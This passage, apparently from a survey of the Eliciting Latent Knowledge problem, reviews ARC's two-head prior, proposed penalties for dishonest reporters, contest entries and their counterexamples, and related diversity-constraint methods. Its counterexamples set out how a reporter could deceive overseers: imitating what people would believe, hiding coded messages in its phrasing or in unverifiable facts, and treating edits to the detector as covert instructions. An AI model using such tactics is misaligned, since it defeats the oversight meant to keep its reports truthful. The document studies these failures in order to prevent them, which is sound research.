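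The commenter also asked whether such a system could ever give correct answers that a person couldn't, for example by translating German for somebody who doesn't speak it. Hubinger answered that the heads have to agree only on questions that people get right, and should disagree about the vault's tampered footage.

### Simple and complex labels

Christiano's second step is meant to break the tie slightly in favour of honesty, using two ways of labelling. In the simple process, a person in the scene answers the question, as a guard might after watching the footage. In the complex process, labellers collect all the evidence they can, such as footage from extra cameras, several guards' accounts and computer logs, and use AI assistants to work out the answer. They can also label imagined scenes generated by a model.

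The small dataset contains only cases where the simple process is right. The large dataset adds some cases where the simple process is wrong and the complex process catches the mistake. Christiano suggests adding about one such case for every ten in the small dataset. In the vault example, the large dataset could be the 90 scenes that people can judge plus 9 staged thefts in which the developer tampered with the camera.

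The two heads must agree on the small dataset, but only the first head has to fit the large one, and the developer uses the first head's answers. A head that imitates the guard can't be first, because it gets the staged thefts wrong. A head that imitates the complex process still matches every label. Christiano assumes that it takes 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for imitating the simple process, and compares the possible pairs:

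| First head | Second head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates simple process | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Imitates complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | N + 10,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Honest | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Imitates complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Imitates simple process | Above N + 1,000 if agreement saves little |

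The pair that needs the fewest bits now has an honest first head. The pair of imitators in the last row could change this, because they might also save bits by agreeing. Christiano expects their saving to be small, because on ordinary scenes the complex process mostly reaches the same answer as the simple one, so a match between them is not very surprising.

The honest pair leads the complex imitator by 1,000 bits, so it can still win if agreement saves slightly fewer bits than the honest head requires. If agreement saves 9,500 bits, the honest pair needs N + 1,500 bits and still wins. If it saves 6,000, the honest pair needs N + 5,000, and the imitator of the complex process wins with N + 2,000.

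Christiano expects the complex process to be harder to imitate mainly because its labellers have help from AI assistants. A network can't easily simulate other networks as large as itself, so predicting what the labellers would conclude with that help should require some extra machinery. His biggest worry is that imitating the simple process efficiently may require the same machinery. He calls the whole set of assumptions somewhat heroic.

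All this assumes that the labels contain no predictable mistakes. An imitator would fit such mistakes better, and with enough data that would outweigh any number of bits saved. Christiano thinks some mistakes are tolerable. For example, if a labeller miscounts the chairs in a room because one is hidden, and the network doesn't know about that chair either, the wrong label gives imitation no advantage.

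### How the honest solution can lose

Hubinger tested the first step by playing both sides of a game. The defender proposes a prior and an honest solution, and the attacker looks for a dishonest solution that the same prior favours more. He assumed perfect labels and asked only whether an honest solution could do as well under the prior as a dishonest one.

In the original proposal, the number of bits saved is roughly the size of the simplest model of people under which the two heads agree. A defender of the proposal needs this to equal the number of bits it takes to specify the honest head.

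One objection is that the saving appears only if the first stage contains everything except the model of people. If specifying that division takes many bits, honesty is again at a disadvantage, which Hubinger calls the bit-splitting problem. The squared penalties in Christiano's score favour doing half of everything in each stage, including half of the model of people, because two half moves incur a smaller total penalty than one full move. Under a penalty proportional to the size of the change, the totals would be equal. Hubinger suggests a network that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to its size. He had no satisfactory solution at the time, but he also thought the problem might not arise in real networks.

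### Saving bits with other conditions

The second head matters only for checking agreement, so Hubinger replaces it with a head that outputs "pass" or "fail". This makes it easier to see a weakness, which is that the first stage can use the check to impose any condition on the second stage. Describing the condition adds complexity, but the saving applies whether or not the condition has anything to do with honesty.

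An attacker could require the world model to be logically consistent. The first stage would then contain little more than an imitating head and a consistency check, and the second would contain the whole world model. Only a small fraction of possible world models are consistent, so the saving could be very large.

The defender can answer by requiring both consistency and agreement, but the two may save some of the same bits. Suppose consistency saves S bits, 3,000 of which agreement would also have saved. Agreement then saves only 7,000 more. Not counting the bits the checks take, the honest solution takes N + 11,000 − S − 7,000, or N + 4,000 − S, while imitation takes N + 1,000 − S, which is still 3,000 fewer. Hubinger calls this the composition problem. He proposes fixing it with a prior that has many rounds, in which consistency comes first and the honest head also benefits from it. He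 had not worked out the details and thought this prior might be extremely difficult to implement.

A more damaging condition would require the world model to predict the second half of every training clip from the first half. A world model that can do this probably already represents people and how they talk. Agreement then saves almost no further bits, and honesty again takes nearly 10,000 bits more than imitation. Hubinger thought this dataset conditioning problem was probably the most fatal one for the original proposal.

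He proposes fixing this by applying the check to every possible input instead of the training set. An attacker who wants to exploit real footage must then specify which inputs are real, which may be about as hard as specifying the world model. To enforce this, the developer could train a second network to search for inputs that fail the check.

Recognising real data may still take little computation. If the training set contains documents with a cryptographic signature, the attacker can require good predictions only for documents signed with that key. A searching network that has seen the training set can present those documents but can't forge new ones, so the attack works. To prevent this, Hubinger proposes keeping the training set away from the searching network, which would make that network hard to train.

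### A world without awkward events

If the heads must agree on every input, they must agree even on tampered footage and other inputs that people get wrong, where an honest head should disagree with an imitating one. The defender therefore needs to require agreement only on questions that the modelled person should understand. If the defender instead exempts every question the person actually gets wrong, every disagreement is excused and the check has no effect. Hubinger didn't find a simple definition of "should understand", but he thought one probably exists.

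The next attack changes the modelled people instead. His example is a person who lives for a million years. Nobody like that appears in the training data, and predicting what they would say might take many bits. Modelling people who never choose to live that long could take fewer bits, because the event then never happens and the heads' outputs about it never need to match. In the vault example, the network might model thieves who never attempt some complicated kind of theft. The two heads would match, but the owner would get no warning of such a theft because the detector would never predict one.

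Christiano's fix is to put a stop-gradient on the honest head, like the one on SimSiam's target. Gradient descent can then reduce the difference only by improving the imitating head's answer, so making the world simpler for the honest head no longer helps. Christiano was uneasy about the change because it made the method much harder to analyse as a whole, even though it also made the method look more likely to work.

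Hubinger built a version he could analyse, which uses two copies of the second-stage parameters. The honest head reads an old copy, the imitating head reads a new one, and the procedure restarts if the copies differ. Avoiding an event changes what the honest head reads, but this no longer makes a matching new copy easier to find.

In his calculation, the repair doubles the number of bits that avoiding an event must save to be worthwhile. Roughly, if it takes 100 bits to model people who avoid the event, avoidance must now save more than 200 bits elsewhere, instead of more than 100. Avoiding an event that is very complicated to model could still save that much. Hubinger suspected that repeating the trick would raise the threshold as far as necessary, but he hadn't done the analysis. His version also requires drawing the old copy uniformly from all possible models, which is probably impossible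 with neural networks. He hoped that an ordinary stop-gradient would have the same effect, but he had no strong argument that it does.

### "Rocks for brains"

The exception for questions that people can't understand creates another problem. If the modelled person understands nothing, the exception covers every question, so the heads never have to agree and the check always passes. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem.

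A person who understands nothing couldn't have produced the labels, so the network can't use a model of one and still fit the data. But such a model still limits the saving. If the person takes 50 bits to describe, at least one second draw in 2⁵⁰ will pass the check, so passing it can't save more than 50 bits. An honest solution would then need at least N + 10,950 bits, while imitation would still need N + 1,000.

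Checking only the training set avoids this, but brings back dataset conditioning. Hubinger describes the choice as "pick your poison". The solution he finds most promising is to replace the exception with a fixed class of basic questions that any competent person would answer correctly. The check would then apply no matter how little the modelled person understood. The class must be easy to describe without mentioning people, but he didn't think this requirement would be especially hard to meet.

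### Questions with more than one honest answer

A further objection applies even if the bit count works out. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" has one honest answer, but "What happened last night?" has thousands, most of them useless, so answering it requires deciding what is worth mentioning. A commenter argued that a head that always made the same choice as a person would need something very close to a model of that person, which would blur the difference between honesty and imitation.

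Christiano suggested requiring only that the imitating head find the honest head's answer plausible. People could settle open questions by debating which answer is better, and use the honest head to check closed questions along the way. The commenter replied that this moves the problem to the judge of the debate. Hubinger was more hopeful that a head trained on narrow questions would also answer open ones honestly, but he said the hard part is becoming confident that training has produced an honest head.

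### From theory to training

All of this is theory, and nobody appears to have published an implementation of the two-stage method. Computing the integral directly would require running a second optimisation inside every step of the first. Christiano hoped to alternate small steps of the two instead, as developers do when they train an image generator against a network trained to detect its fakes. He also doubted that many of the specific details would survive. ARC's later report on the vault includes only a related algorithm, which penalises reporters that work with many different detectors.

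The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out the proposal, because the theorem assumes indifference, and Christiano's method is meant to break that assumption by changing which parameters are simple to specify.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) pursues a similar aim by other means. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells the model which level applies. At deployment, the developer asks for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. The oversight levels resemble the simple and complex labels, but the model must extrapolate beyond the best labelling process instead of saving bits through agreement. If it extrapolates only to a somewhat better-informed person, it is still a human simulator.

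*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses different wording for questions about whether something is true and questions about what a person would say about it. In the vault, the owner could ask for the probability that the diamond is on the pedestal and, separately, for the probability that a guard would say so. The paper claims only a partial solution, for knowledge the system can put into words. Its training objective penalises stated probabilities that are inconsistent with one another and requires the system's explanations to improve its predictions.

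## Regularizers meant to favour the honest reporter

The two-head method tries to make an honest reporter as cheap to describe as an imitator. A developer could also try to make the imitator more expensive, by adding a regularizer to the loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Christiano and colleagues use 0.1 in their sketches. If the honest reporter and the human simulator both match every label, their answer losses are equal, and training favours whichever has the lower penalty, however small λ is. If the labels contain predictable mistakes, the simulator can copy them and get a lower answer loss than the honest reporter. If the difference is 0.02 and λ is 0.1, the honest reporter's penalty has to be more than 0.2 lower than the simulator's for training to favour it.

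Because the two reporters give the same answers on labelled scenes, the penalty has to measure something else, such as how they compute those answers. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out a penalty based on how the reporters compute their answers.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC tests such penalties on paper, in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a world where the method might fail, including how the detector works internally and how people reason. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the scenario is implausible or contradicts itself, and can ask for more detail. If the scenario remains plausible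 and consistent, the builder needs a new method.

Only clear failures count, usually cases where the detector correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but the reporter answers "no" when asked whether the event happened. A good test case is a theft in which the thief swaps the diamond for a fake in seconds. It would not work to have the thief replace the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because people could disagree about whether the original diamond was still there.

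A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that the method will fail in practice, because the breaker doesn't have to argue that the imagined world is likely. In most of ARC's scenarios the detector reasons with a Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be much messier. They argue, though, that it would be strange for a method to work on a messy detector and fail on a tidy one. Still, they say that if they were given a powerful AI system with little time to prepare, they would train reporters with many combinations of these penalties.

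### Penalising complexity and computation

In ARC's analysis, a complexity penalty fails because a larger detector may need a larger honest translation, while a model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues considered training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one question. The honest reporter would then have to translate only a few concepts, but a reporter that simulated a human would still need the whole human model. This helps when the detector is small, but with a large enough detector, translating even one concept could take more parameters than modelling a person.

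Penalising computation is more promising, because the detector has already computed what happened and an honest reporter can look up the result. Suppose the honest reporter has to examine 1% of the detector's 10¹³ variables to answer a question, which takes 10¹¹ steps at one step each. If a simulator can reconstruct a person's conclusions from the footage in 10⁹ steps, it needs a hundredth of the computation and the penalty favours it. The penalty favours the honest reporter if the reconstruction takes 10¹² steps, ten times as many as the lookup.

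The counterexample therefore assumes that the training scenes never require very difficult reconstruction. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than their earlier ones, because they can't rule out a set of questions that would favour the honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues would also accept a partial success. The least penalised reporter might translate honestly as one step and then use misleading shortcuts to save computation time. A developer who could separate the two would keep the translation and discard the shortcuts. ARC proposes having people, with AI assistance, try to score well on the same penalised task, and searching for the information that helps them most. An honest translation would be part of that information, and people could use it without the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely,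 that improved penalties would force a typical bad reporter to contain an honest translation.

### Penalising late results

The detector computes the footage last. An honest reporter needs the earlier results that record where the diamond is, while a simulator needs the footage. A developer could let the reporter choose which activations to read and penalize it for all the computation that produced them. The penalty has to include the reporter's own computation too. Otherwise the reporter could read only the raw input and redo the detector's computation without penalty.

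Suppose the detector processes a night minute by minute, using one unit of computation per minute. A thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera at minute 5 and leaves with the diamond at minute 10. The picture tears at minute 50. An honest reporter can answer "no" after 10 units when asked whether the diamond is still there at the end of the night. The simulator needs 50 units before it can predict that a viewer will notice the tear.

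Now suppose the thief tampers with the camera at minute 5 so well that no viewer will notice, and doesn't decide whether to take the diamond until minute 30. An honest reporter has to read to at least minute 30. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It answers "safe" after 5 units, which is wrong if the thief takes the diamond.

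Training can reward this shortcut even when every label is correct. If a training scene has a thief who tampers and then leaves empty-handed, "safe" is the correct label, and the shortcut reaches it 25 units sooner.

Several people later proposed limiting how much of the detector's state the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses what to read, the same problem returns, because a few activations may be enough to determine what people will believe but not what is true. The developer could instead choose in advance which activations the reporter reads for each question. But the detector might store its knowledge as a list of claims, in an order that depends on what it detected first, so no fixed position would always hold the diamond's location.

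### Penalising reporters that work with many detectors

An honest reporter is like a dictionary for one detector. It might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would give nonsense answers for a detector that uses those variables for something else. A simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any detector that stores footage in the same way. ARC proposed penalising reporters that work with many detectors, in addition to penalising their complexity.

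Nobody can count all possible detectors, so the method searches for the simplest one that gives plausible answers when paired with the reporter. Roughly,

cost = size of reporter + (size of real detector − size of simplest compatible detector)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector has size 1,000, an honest reporter has size 200 and a simulator has size 50. Each reporter's penalty is its own size plus the difference between the detector's size and that of the simplest detector compatible with that reporter. If the simplest detector compatible with the honest reporter has size 600, the honest reporter's penalty is 200 + 400 = 600. If a detector of size 100 is enough for the simulator, the simulator's penalty is 50 + 900 = 950. The penalty therefore favours the honest reporter, even though it is four times as large as the simulator.

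A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising what its detector should look like. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the detector against what it memorised. If the check succeeds, it simulates a person; otherwise it answers nonsensically. Only the real detector is compatible with this reporter, so the bracketed term is zero. In the example, the bad reporter still loses to the honest one because memorising the detector increases its size to 1,050.

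The result reverses if the detector is simple to describe. For example, a physics simulation could track an enormous number of atoms with a few laws. If such a detector has size 100, the penalty is 150 for the spot-checking simulator and still at least 200 for the honest reporter.

A real detector would have to describe the laws of physics and also the people in the scene, whose psychology is complicated. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, since both reporters convey equally well how people answer questions, but they don't consider the matter settled. They see significant promise in the method when the reporter is much simpler than the detector, which they think is typical.

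### Penalising inconsistency across scenes

A simulator considers each scene separately, so its answers can look suspicious together even when each one looks reasonable. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an action looks harmless to people, such as repeatedly reading the same location in the camera's memory, but the detector has learned that it can corrupt the camera. When the action occurs, the detector assigns independent probabilities of 49% to tampering and 1% to the vault stopping the robber. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. People don't know that the action matters and would assign 1% to each possibility.

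An honest reporter gives the detector's figures, while the simulator starts from the footage. Whenever the diamond looks safe, the simulator assigns tampering and a successful defence equal probability, because a person would. Over all these scenes, it gives each a probability of about 25% but almost never reports both together, whereas they would occur together about 6% of the time if they were independent. The correlation between tampering and a successful defence is roughly −0.3 in the simulator's answers and 0 in the honest reporter's.

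People could use this pattern without understanding how the camera works. They would notice that the diamond looks safe after the action far more often than they expected. In such cases, a strong negative correlation suggests that the reporter is choosing between explanations of the footage.

In the counterexample, the bad reporter tries to make its answers look consistent. It starts with the simulator's answers, finds pairs of claims whose correlation would look suspicious, and shifts its answers in the opposite direction while keeping them compatible with the footage. To choose the direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. Finding these errors by running the full detector on many scenes would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal the same errors. If the detector is a trillion times the size of the human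 model, the reporter can run this intermediate model many times and still use less computation than an honest translation.

Christiano and colleagues call their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and they think a check that gives honesty a large advantage may well exist. They compare this to a problem in computer science, where a weak questioner interrogates powerful witnesses. A single witness can work out the most convincing reply to each question, but two witnesses who can't communicate have to keep to one story without knowing each other's questions, which can be far harder. A reporter is in a similar position to the two witnesses if the developer picks the comparison scenes at random.

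In 2021, ARC was most excited about an approach that favours reporters whose answers are consistent for simpler reasons. Suppose one neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room at minute 10, another tracks the same thing at minute 11, and the two are strongly connected. An honest reporter's answers for the two minutes then match for a short, local reason, while a simulator's answers match because it searched for a story that fits the footage. But Christiano and colleagues admit that they don't have a good definition of a "reason".

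### Rewarding answers that vary with the detector's state

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new methods. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already published.

Many entrants noticed that a simulator gives identical answers for identical footage, even if the detector's state is different. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the state changes or are hard to predict. But a reporter can use the state as a random seed. If asked whether a thief who is now out of sight left by the roof or the tunnel, it could answer "roof" when some irrelevant activation is above its average and "tunnel" otherwise. A person would accept either answer because the footage is compatible with both, and the answer varies with the state without revealing anything about the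 thief. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating honestly, adding a random seed keeps most of that advantage. ARC gave the best proposals of this kind honourable mentions instead of prizes.

One of these entries tries to make the reporter depend on the detector's beliefs about the vault. It first finds the direction in which a small change to those beliefs would change the answer most, called the gradient, g. It then removes from g every component that would also change the predicted footage, which leaves g′. The penalty is

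|g| / |g′|

where the bars mean length. Suppose the detector has only two beliefs, one about what the camera will show and one about where the diamond is. For a simulator, g is (1, 0), and removing the footage component leaves nothing, so the penalty is infinite. For an honest reporter, g is (0, 1) and the penalty is 1. A reporter that depends on both, with g at (0.6, 0.8), has a penalty of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

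The entrants believe that ARC wrongly grouped their proposal with those that the random seed defeats. Their reporter reads the detector's whole probability distribution, whereas the random-seed reporter's answers vary because it draws a single sample from such a distribution. They accept that a simulator could distort its answers depending on the detector's state, but the distorted answers would be further from the labels and so increase the answer loss.

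That is a good reply to large distortions, but small ones may still work, because the penalty depends on the direction of g, not its length. When a simulator gives a probability near 1 that the diamond is safe, small changes in the footage may barely affect its answer, so g might be (0.001, 0). Adding an equally slight dependence on something irrelevant changes g to (0.001, 0.001), which reduces the penalty from infinity to about 1.4 and barely affects the answer loss. The entrants would need some way to prevent this, such as a minimum length for g′.

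Another counterexample they found is that the detector may already contain a model of what a person would think if shown any given footage. A reporter could consult that model, and the reporter's answers might then depend only slightly on the part of the state that produces the footage.

### Rewarding answers that help a second AI

Random variation isn't useful, so many entrants proposed rewarding useful answers. In the most common version, the reporter gets a higher reward when a second AI system can use its answers to guess the detector's activations more accurately. Honest answers should help because they describe the state in a simple form. Answers that use the state as a random seed may also contain information about it, but a second system with limited computing power might not be able to extract it.

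The reporter can cheat by hiding messages in its phrasing. It could write "the diamond is safe" when some activation is high and "the diamond is secure" when it's low. A choice between two phrasings carries one bit, so 100 answers could carry 100 bits about the state without changing their meaning to the owner.

A dishonest reporter can also answer arbitrarily wherever people don't know the truth. Suppose that ten doors inside the vault are out of the camera's view, and that each is shut 95% of the time, independently of the others. An honest answer about one door carries about 0.29 bits on average, since it's nearly always "shut". An arbitrary code can use "open" and "shut" equally often, so each answer carries a full bit, and ten answers give the helper 10 bits instead of about 2.9. ARC considered both kinds of message almost always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals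 that such messages defeated.

Stronger proposals restricted answers to a few fixed options, to remove the choice of phrasing, and required answers to be consistent with one another. A reporter then can't invent each door's position separately if the doors share a lock. It has to encode its message in a complete and coherent story about parts of the world that people can't check. That story could easily be about the far side of the moon, but a developer could refuse questions about it. Tampering is harder to exclude. Once it is possible, the footage leaves many facts open, including whether anyone tampered at all, and the reporter can encode its message in its answers about those facts.

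This second counterexample requires the extra pessimistic assumption that a reporter can efficiently encode messages in coherent stories, so ARC awarded prizes to proposals that only it could defeat. Simpler codes did form in Dingeto's invented world, where the describer used facts that the activation couldn't contain.

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a design that builds the helper into the detector. The system predicts the second half of the footage, but the part that makes the prediction receives no activations from the part that processed the first half. It can only send questions to the reporter and receive answers. Developers also train the reporter on questions that people have answered, to keep its language ordinary.

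Suppose a thief has fitted a device that will cut the power at midnight, and a person watching the first half of the footage wouldn't recognise it. When the predicting part queries an honest reporter about whether anything will interrupt the power, the reporter outputs "yes", and the system correctly predicts a dark screen. A simulator outputs "no", as a person would, so the system's prediction is wrong. The simulator therefore increases the prediction loss on scenes like this, which people can't label.

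The predicting part could get around this by asking for the raw input or by learning a code with the reporter. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar propose penalties for long answers, for unnecessarily varied answers, and for questions and answers that don't resemble human ones. They accept that simple penalties don't solve the general problem of hidden messages. Giving the predicting part only short answers could also make the detector less accurate, although they think the loss may be small if a summary such as "the diamond is still in the room" is enough to predict the footage.

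### Intervening on the detector

Abram Demski's winning proposal tests the reporter on altered states of the detector. A person starts with an ordinary scene and chooses a change, such as someone having stolen the diamond. The method finds the smallest edit to the detector's state that makes the reporter answer "stolen", recomputes everything that follows from the edit, and asks the reporter more questions. The person then judges whether the new answers make sense together.

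With an honest reporter, the edit should change the detector's record of where the diamond is. The recalculation might then predict that a guard finds an empty pedestal in the morning, and the reporter's other answers would be consistent with the diamond being gone. A plain simulator responds only to the footage, so the edit has to change the predicted footage, and the diamond might vanish from it with no thief, no alarm and no reaction from the guard.

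The test depends on a small edit that changes the detector's information about the diamond and leaves the rest intact. No such edit exists if that information is scattered through the detector in a way that varies from scene to scene.

In that case a bad reporter can fake the intervention. Suppose it monitors one activation that always has the same value in ordinary scenes. While the value is normal, the reporter simulates a person. Any other value is a coded instruction, such as "answer as if someone had stolen the diamond". The reporter then gives answers a person would find plausible for that story. Changing one activation is a much smaller edit than changing every record of the diamond's location, so the search for the smallest edit selects it, and the reporter passes.

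The developer could add noise to the detector's state to destroy the instruction. But the reporter could read the same code from many places, and enough noise to erase every copy might also disrupt an honest translation.

### Small changes between scenes and between detectors

Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the world barely changes. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then in 0.5, 0.25 and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. The honest reporter answers "stolen" every time, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen goes up too fast to see.

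To penalize a reporter for changing its answer sharply when the world has changed only slightly, a developer has to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the distance between the detector's states. But if the detector stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the state and reverses its meaning. The honest reporter then has to change its answer sharply, and it is penalized for doing so.

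Others proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger detectors and penalising only the change from each reporter to the next. If the first reporter is honest, a small update might keep it honest, while switching to simulation would take a larger one. ARC connects this to the common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

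The counterexample is a detector that acquires a completely new way of predicting. The detector may give the new method little weight at first, but an honest reporter needs a whole new translation for it immediately. If that translation is more complicated than simulating a person, the simpler update is to add a simulator for the new method only. The reporter would then be honest about some of the detector's knowledge and imitate people on the rest, depending on how the detector stores it.

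### Evidence from trained models

There is little direct evidence on how these penalties affect trained models. The closest test of a limit on complexity and computation comes from linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of activations and are too simple to model human reasoning. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) revisits the experiment in which such probes recovered correct answers from the "quirky" models even when the models' outputs were wrong. So a very restricted reporter can be more truthful than the model's output. But this works only if the truth is easy to read from the activations, and ARC's counterexamples concern detectors where it isn't.

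EleutherAI's VINC-S comes closest to testing consistency penalties, and its results were discouraging. They are only weak evidence about ARC's proposal, because VINC-S compared rewordings of one statement, while ARC would compare correlations across many scenes.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) puts the idea of usefulness to a second AI into practice, as a test rather than a training reward. The second AI receives a transcript of a language model's behaviour and a claim about how that behaviour would differ if the input were changed. It estimates the probability that the claim is true, and can consult reporters that read the model's activations, including natural language autoencoders, up to five times per claim. Its estimates are compared with those of an AI that sees only the transcript. The correct answers come from actually changing the input. Because the reporters aren't trained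 on the score, training doesn't encourage them to develop a code with this particular AI. This removes ARC's main objection, which would return if developers began to train reporters on the score.

Some contest entries resembled *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* and could likewise produce a model that simulates a slightly better evaluator. Labelling every example with the quality of its evaluator helps, because one fixed evaluator can't reproduce the mistakes made at every quality level. But the developer then has to ask for a level that never occurred in training, and a model that has learned how the training data was generated could treat that level as an error in the data.

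The counterexamples to the main proposals each depend on an assumption that researchers could investigate in trained networks:

| Penalty or reward | How a bad reporter still wins | What the counterexample assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise computation | Infers a person's beliefs cheaply from the footage | Training scenes need no very hard inference |
| Penalise late results | Answers once it knows what people will believe | Beliefs can be settled before the facts |
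| Penalise working with many detectors | Checks which detector it has, and gives nonsense with others | The detector has a short description |
| Penalise inconsistency | Adjusts its answers to remove suspicious patterns | A small model can reveal people's errors |
| Reward variation with the state | Uses the state as a random seed | Simulation is much cheaper than translation |
| Reward usefulness to a second AI | Encodes messages in facts people can't check | Coherent stories can carry codes efficiently |
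| Test answers under interventions | Recognises the edit and reads it as an instruction | No small edit changes one fact cleanly |

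## Making the components differ

A diversity constraint requires components to differ in their data, inputs, structure or predictions, so that they don't all settle on one solution. Developers use these constraints for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to keep two components from making the same errors, so that comparing their answers reveals more mistakes. This works best when both components are accurate and fail on different scenes. The second is to get several candidate solutions from one training set, so that a few extra labels can pick out the right one. This can work even if all the other candidates are badly wrong.

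### Different inputs, data and starting parameters

The most direct way to keep the components from making the same errors is to give them different inputs, as with the vault's camera and microphone. This isn't possible for a reporter that reads the detector's state.

Developers can also divide the training data. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) describes a shared network for atomic structures with several output heads. It compares giving the heads random, overlapping samples of the data with giving them separate portions with no shared examples. Separate data makes the heads differ more and reduces their shared bias, but accuracy can fall significantly if the dataset is already very small. The vault's archive has 20 visible thefts, so five reporters would get four each. None of them would get a correctly labelled tampered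 scene, so dividing the data wouldn't separate their errors on such scenes.

The easiest option is to train the same network several times from different random starting parameters. But every run uses the same data, and gradient descent tends to settle on the simplest feature that fits the data (simplicity bias). If every theft in the training footage happened at night, ten networks from ten starting points could all learn to detect darkness. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, observed something similar in a toy task with three input features, where independently trained networks all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three. Different starting parameters do sometimes produce different results, as they did for the probes in the experiment about Alice and companies.

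### Resisting each other's weaknesses

Two networks that receive the same inputs and are trained to agree can lose whatever differences they had. In *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition*, Qiao, Shen and colleagues (2018) trained two networks to read house numbers from photographs, using 1,000 labelled images and about 72,000 unlabelled ones. A consistency loss pushed the networks towards the same predictions on the unlabelled images. Around the 400th of 600 passes through the data, accuracy on held-out images suddenly dropped, although the label loss and the consistency loss both looked normal.

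Qiao and colleagues suspected that the networks had "collapsed into each other", meaning that they had become near-copies, not that their outputs had stopped varying. To check, they used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a particular network misclassify them. At about the same point in training, the examples crafted against one network began to cause errors in the other as well.

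Their remedy is to train each network to resist the examples crafted against its partner. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the two networks' predictions for image x, and let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the versions of x crafted to fool each of them. Then

difference loss = H( p₁(x), p₂(g₁(x)) ) + H( p₂(x), p₁(g₂(x)) )

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the second prediction gives little probability to an outcome that has a high probability in the first. Suppose network 1 gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 on the original footage. If network 2 also gives 0.9 on the altered footage, the first term is 0.33. If the alteration also fools network 2, which then gives 0.1, the term is 2.08.

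With this loss added, the error rate on house numbers was 3.61%, compared with 3.86% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was 9.03% against 10.55%. Training eight networks together reduced the error rate to 3.29% on house numbers and 8.35% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with labels for a tenth of the images, the error rate was 46.5%, compared with 52.2% for training on the labelled tenth alone and 30.4% for training with every label.

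The constraint trains the networks to be fooled by different crafted changes, but they may still make the same mistakes on ordinary scenes. It also uses the partner's verdict as the target, even when that verdict is wrong. If both networks confidently label night thefts "safe", and still do so on each other's altered footage, the difference loss and the consistency loss are both close to zero.

### Training with changing partners

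Two components can also share a private convention, which depends on each having learned the other's habits. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces a training method that makes those habits unreliable. It illustrates the method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and both score if they choose the same one. Nine levers look identical and are worth 1 point, while the tenth is worth 0.9.

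Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. An agent from another pair has probably settled on a different one, so strangers who choose this way score 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. Other-play trains an agent with a partner whose identical levers are shuffled at random:

π* = the strategy π that maximises the average over φ of J( π₁, φ(π₂) )

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, J is their expected score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Under this objective the best choice is the 0.9-point lever, because no relabelling affects it. The agents score 0.1 points less with their usual partner and about 0.79 points more with a stranger.

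Hu and colleagues then tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints about colour or rank. The colours are interchangeable, so the method shuffles them differently for each player.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
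| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with familiar partners are almost identical, so they can't be used to judge how far an agent depends on a code. In one ordinary pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its test partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

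Twenty people from a board game club also played with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained in the ordinary way. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Other-play didn't eliminate every code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with other-play tend to settle on a convention based on rank, which the method doesn't shuffle. Rotating partners didn't prevent incompatible codes either. Hu and colleagues trained two groups of four agents, changing partners within each group, and the groups developed different uses for colour hints. The two groups still scored about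 20 when paired with each other, but only because they seldom gave such hints.

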